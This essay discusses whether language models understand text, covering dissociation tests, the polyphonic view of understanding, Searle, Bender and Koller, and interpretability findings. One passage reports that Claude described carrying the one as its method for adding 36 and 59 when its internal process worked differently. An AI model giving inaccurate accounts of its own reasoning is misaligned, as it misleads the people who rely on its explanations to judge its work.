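Suppose, using invented figures, that people who lack an ability fail a test 60% of the time and people who have it fail 2% of the time. A failure is then 30 times as likely from someone who lacks the ability. If models that lack it also fail 60% of the time, but models that have it fail 30% of the time because of other obstacles, the ratio is only 2. A failure would then be weaker evidence that a model lacks the ability than that a person does. Millière and Rathkopf criticise the opposite practice, in which failures count more against models than against people.

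Success may also be weaker evidence of understanding in a model than in a person. Mancoridis and colleagues argue that exams designed for people may miss a model's misunderstandings, and *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* adds that the model's training data may have included the test questions. Strange errors are thus a good reason to distrust both passes and failures on tests made for people.

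### One understanding or several

In people, the abilities that come with understanding usually go together. Someone who can explain a procedure can normally carry it out and spot mistakes in it. In *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, the philosophers Queloz and Beckmann (2026) call this cross-capacity integration and argue that we should not assume a language model has it.

They cite research on how Anthropic's Claude adds 36 and 59. One internal pathway estimates that the sum is near 92, another determines that it ends in 5, and together they give the correct answer, 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the schoolbook method of carrying the one, which is valid but is not the method it used. People also misdescribe how they reached an answer.

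Queloz and Beckmann call the usual picture of human understanding "monophonic", because in it all these abilities come from a single source. They call language models "polyphonic", because many mechanisms of uneven quality contribute to each output. In the rhyming example, they think GPT-4o may have some understanding, since it could explain the scheme and recognise the bad rhyme. The mechanism needed to write the line might have been missing, inactive, misapplied or overridden, and we can't tell which from the output alone.

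They illustrate this with a model trained to predict the turns of Manhattan taxis. Its routes sometimes implied streets that could not exist, and an earlier team concluded that it had not learned the city's map. In a forthcoming analysis with a colleague, the two philosophers report recovering an accurate map from the model's activations. The errors came from a weak signal about the taxi's location on the map. A driver who knows the city but has lost track of the last few turns could make similar mistakes.

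By their definition, a model understands what it is doing in a particular case if "sound circuitry" controls the output, meaning circuitry that reflects the structure of the subject closely enough to give reliable answers. They distinguish the depth of understanding, which is how accurate and general this circuitry is, from its hold, which is how reliably the model uses it. A claim that a model understands something must also specify the task and the range of cases.

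A dissociation would therefore limit the scope of a model's understanding without settling whether it has any. That seems a sensible way to report such a result, but critics can still be right about a particular output. If no sound circuitry controlled the bad line in GPT-4o's poem, the model did not understand what it was doing when it wrote that line. The possibility of hidden competence also doesn't show that there is any, so somebody has to find it, as in the taxi model.

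Mitchell and Krakauer (2022), in *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models*, also consider that understanding may take several forms. They cite a survey of 480 language-processing researchers, in which 51% agreed that a model trained only on text could in principle understand language in some non-trivial sense. They argue that human understanding depends on concepts, internal models of things and events that let people make predictions, draw analogies, reason about what would have happened otherwise and explain things to others.

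*Understanding Understanding* (2024) does not offer its own definition of understanding but suggests that there may be distinct "modes" of it. If a model wrote well but comprehended badly, its mode would differ from the human one, in which these abilities normally support each other. The paper leaves open whether to call such a mode understanding. If the two abilities did not dissociate, the model would look more human, but it could still be relying on correlations too subtle for the test's designers to notice.

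### Meaning from text alone

Some theories of understanding make dissociations much less relevant. *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (Searle, 1980) argues that running a program is never enough for understanding. In its thought experiment, a person who knows no Chinese answers Chinese questions convincingly by following rules in books, without understanding the questions or the answers.

The person in Searle's Chinese room could write stories and answer questions about them equally well by following rules, so even without a dissociation, Searle would conclude that the person doesn't understand Chinese. If the rules for answering questions were worse than the rules for writing stories, there would be a dissociation, but the person would understand no less Chinese than before. Someone who accepts this argument therefore doesn't need lesion studies and can't cite them as further support for it.

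The weak point in Searle's Chinese room argument is its inference that the whole room doesn't understand Chinese because the person inside doesn't. Presumably no single part of a Chinese speaker's brain understands Chinese by itself, so a system can understand something that its parts don't. Searle also says a machine must have "causal powers equal to those of the brain" to understand, and no set of test scores could show whether a machine has them.

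Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, also doubt that text alone is enough for understanding, but their argument leads to predictions. They define meaning as a relation *M* between expressions *e* and the communicative intents *i* that people use them to convey, and understanding as working out *i* from *e*. Text contains expressions but no intents, so they argue that a model trained only on text cannot learn *M*.

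Bender and Koller imagine an octopus that taps an undersea cable between two islands and learns to predict one islander's replies to the other. It then cuts the cable and takes that islander's place. It manages small talk well, and when the other islander describes a coconut catapult, it replies "Cool idea, great job!", which works only because she supplies the meaning. But when she asks how to fight off a bear with some sticks, it has no useful advice.

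Bender and Koller's octopus fails when asked for help with a bear because it can't generate a useful answer. Their argument therefore implies trouble with any task that requires connecting words to the world, not a general gap between writing and comprehension. They also say that the octopus could not pick out a coconut from a set of real objects. Text-only comprehension tests never include this kind of task. Gul and Artzi's picture game comes closer, but a model trained on pictures learns from more than text.

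A dissociation on text questions would therefore be compatible with their view but give it little support. An octopus good enough at predicting text might pass tests of both abilities. Success on novel practical problems would be better evidence against their view, because they expect a system trained only on text to fail a sufficiently sensitive test. In 2019, GPT-2 answered their bear prompt with "You're not going to get away with this!" A current chatbot would almost certainly do better, but the argument covers only systems trained to predict text, and developers also train chatbots on human feedback and often on images.

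### What produces the text

In an earlier paper, Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, look for understanding in a model's internal workings. They start from the idea that to understand something is to grasp how its parts connect, and distinguish three kinds of understanding:

- **Conceptual understanding** connects different descriptions of the same thing. Claude 3 Sonnet, for example, has an internal representation of the Golden Gate Bridge that responds to descriptions in several languages and to pictures.
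- **State-of-the-world understanding** connects facts and keeps track of changes. A small model that had seen only lists of moves in the board game Othello represented the contents of all 64 squares. When researchers altered a disc in that representation, the model predicted moves that were legal on the altered board.
- **Principled understanding** replaces many memorised cases with a general method, as in the network that learned to add on a loop.

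This kind of evidence bears on whether good writing can show understanding. Queloz and Beckmann describe a test in which Claude 3.5 Haiku read about a pregnant patient with abdominal pain and high blood pressure, then suggested asking about another symptom, "visual disturbances". Researchers traced this answer through an internal representation of pre-eclampsia, a disorder the prompt had not named. When they suppressed the representation, the model's leading suggestion became "decreased appetite", which fitted a different diagnosis.

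The model's answer therefore depended on something like a diagnosis. If the model later failed a question about pre-eclampsia, that would not show that its original answer came only from familiar word sequences. However, this evidence is a single answer from one model. Beckmann and Queloz also stress that models combine such mechanisms with memorised text and crude shortcuts. The Othello model seemed to rely less on its board representation near the end of a game.

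Researchers could also misread what they find inside a model. A circuit that a model uses to answer comprehension questions might be inactive while the model writes a story. Another circuit might be doing the same job, so concluding that the story involved no understanding would be what Queloz and Beckmann call the localisation fallacy. They also warn against dismissing a model's understanding as soon as a crude shortcut turns up. In Claude's addition, neither a rough estimate nor the last digit was enough alone, but together they gave the exact sum.

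On this approach, a dissociation would be a reason to investigate the mechanisms behind each ability. The absence of one would be too, because equal scores can come from good or bad mechanisms.

### When no dissociation appears

A model that understood very little could still pass tests of both abilities, and every lesion could harm both. Queloz and Beckmann cite an experiment in which GPT-2 learned to classify film reviews as positive or negative. It seemed reliable, but it depended on actors' names that tended to appear in one kind of review. Replacing such a name with one that tended to appear in the other kind often reversed the classification.

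A model could also use the same shortcut to write reviews, praising any film with a certain actor in it. Its reviews and judgements would agree, and disabling the attention heads that detect names would harm both. A neuropsychologist could correctly infer that writing and judging shared a system, but that system would contain little more than a list of names.

High scores on comprehension tests can have equally shallow causes. Mitchell and Krakauer describe a test in which the model BERT chose which of two statements was consistent with an argument. BERT did nearly as well as people, but researchers then discovered that words such as "not" helped to predict the answer. When they removed this clue, BERT's accuracy fell to about the level of guessing. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) makes the general point that systems with very different internal organisation can produce the same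 outputs.

Finding no dissociation would still matter to the dispute. If models reliably answered hard questions about their own texts, critics could no longer cite failures on such questions. They would have to rely on an argument like Searle's, which doesn't depend on those failures, or show that the success came from a shortcut. In the film example, researchers could test for a shortcut by swapping the actors' names and checking whether the model's writing and its judgements went wrong together.
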